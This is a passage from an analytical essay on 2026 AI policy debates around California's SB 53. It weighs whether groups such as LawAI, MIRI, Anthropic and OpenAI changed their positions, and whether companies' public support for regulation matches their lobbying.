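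LawAI did not abandon SB 53 in the meantime. In a guide for technical staff at AI companies, it acknowledges that the law "imposes only minimal requirements" on developers and suggests ways employees can strengthen its effect. They can press their company to promise in its safety framework to send California detailed results of its risk assessments of internal models. The promise would bind the company until it revised the framework. Employees could also ask for a similar promise to report near misses, and such a promise would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

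Other incrementalists mostly kept their earlier positions. In February 2026 Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audit provisions might return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported. Newsom signed two verification bills seven months later, while still in office, so Wiener had apparently not taken SB 53's passage as a sign that California would go further so quickly. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues focused on implementing SB 53 well, on the grounds that California's choices would affect AI governance elsewhere.

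In July 2026, 1,134 people inside the companies also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked Washington for a way to slow the race. The letter doesn't show how many of them held a different view a year earlier. The Next Web reported that one signatory, a Google DeepMind employee, still saw a need for government intervention after OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, because only the leading companies are in a position to ease off. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. This is also MIRI's premise about competition.

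The sharpest reversal may have happened among opponents of state AI laws, who belong to neither camp. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that some officials and their allies had treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than AI catastrophe. A draft executive order leaked seven months earlier had called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". By June 2026 the administration had reacted to Mythos by restricting access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Ball considered effectively a licensing system. Ball claimed no change in his own view. He said he had argued against the officials' position for nearly two years, but apologised for not countering it more forcefully while in government.

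### What public statements may hide

This section relies on what groups chose to publish, and they publish partly to persuade. A halt group might have privately decided that SB 53 was more useful than expected but kept quiet because its donors support a treaty. A company might praise binding rules in public while its lobbyists try to weaken them.

There is some evidence that the second thing happened at Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Charlie Bullock, by then LawAI's senior policy director, said it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have displaced certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei had asked for a broader power in his June essay. Bullock agreed with much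 of what Amodei wrote in November but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

Responding to earlier criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft bill left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to have been turned into legal text. He said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He also said a common federal standard makes sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting, the two main subjects of SB 53. Anthropic would apparently accept a federal law that overrode SB 53, which it had helped to pass, if that law were strong enough. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answered that the draft was nothing like a very strong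 standard, and that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it is prepared to ask for.

Similar doubts apply to OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, the company's president was helping to fund a super PAC (a political spending group) that wanted state AI laws preempted while Lehane was praising the state-by-state route. An executive's political donations need not reflect company policy, but these make it harder to treat OpenAI's support for SB 53 as a settled conviction.

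Both companies were preparing to go public when they called for regulation. Critics close to the White House said the companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and burden smaller rivals, NDTV reported. OpenAI had asked for the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and to exempt open models, which would spare most of those rivals. Trump mocked the idea that industry leaders would sincerely request regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. The request is unusually good evidence of alarm if the rules would do that much damage, but weaker evidence if the companies expect Congress to pass something mild or nothing at all.

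Some organisations may have privately changed their minds because of the laws, but it would be surprising if many had. Suppose all five organisations in the table had changed their minds because of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and each had a 30 per cent chance of saying so. If they decided independently, the chance that none would say so is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. Complete silence is more likely than this if the organisations have similar reasons for keeping quiet, because their decisions are then not independent.

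Anthropic's explanations are much stronger evidence than MIRI's silence. Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 and had promised that disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws. Saying that the promise had come true would have flattered the company and helped it answer critics. Amodei instead credited Mythos in June and pointed to the Hugging Face attack in September. As a halt group, MIRI has no comparable reason to give SB 53 credit.

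It should become easier to judge whether Anthropic's shift is sincere. Amodei wrote in November that he would make his legislative proposals one of his top priorities. He preferred federal legislation that left states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong bills. To test this, he suggested that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.
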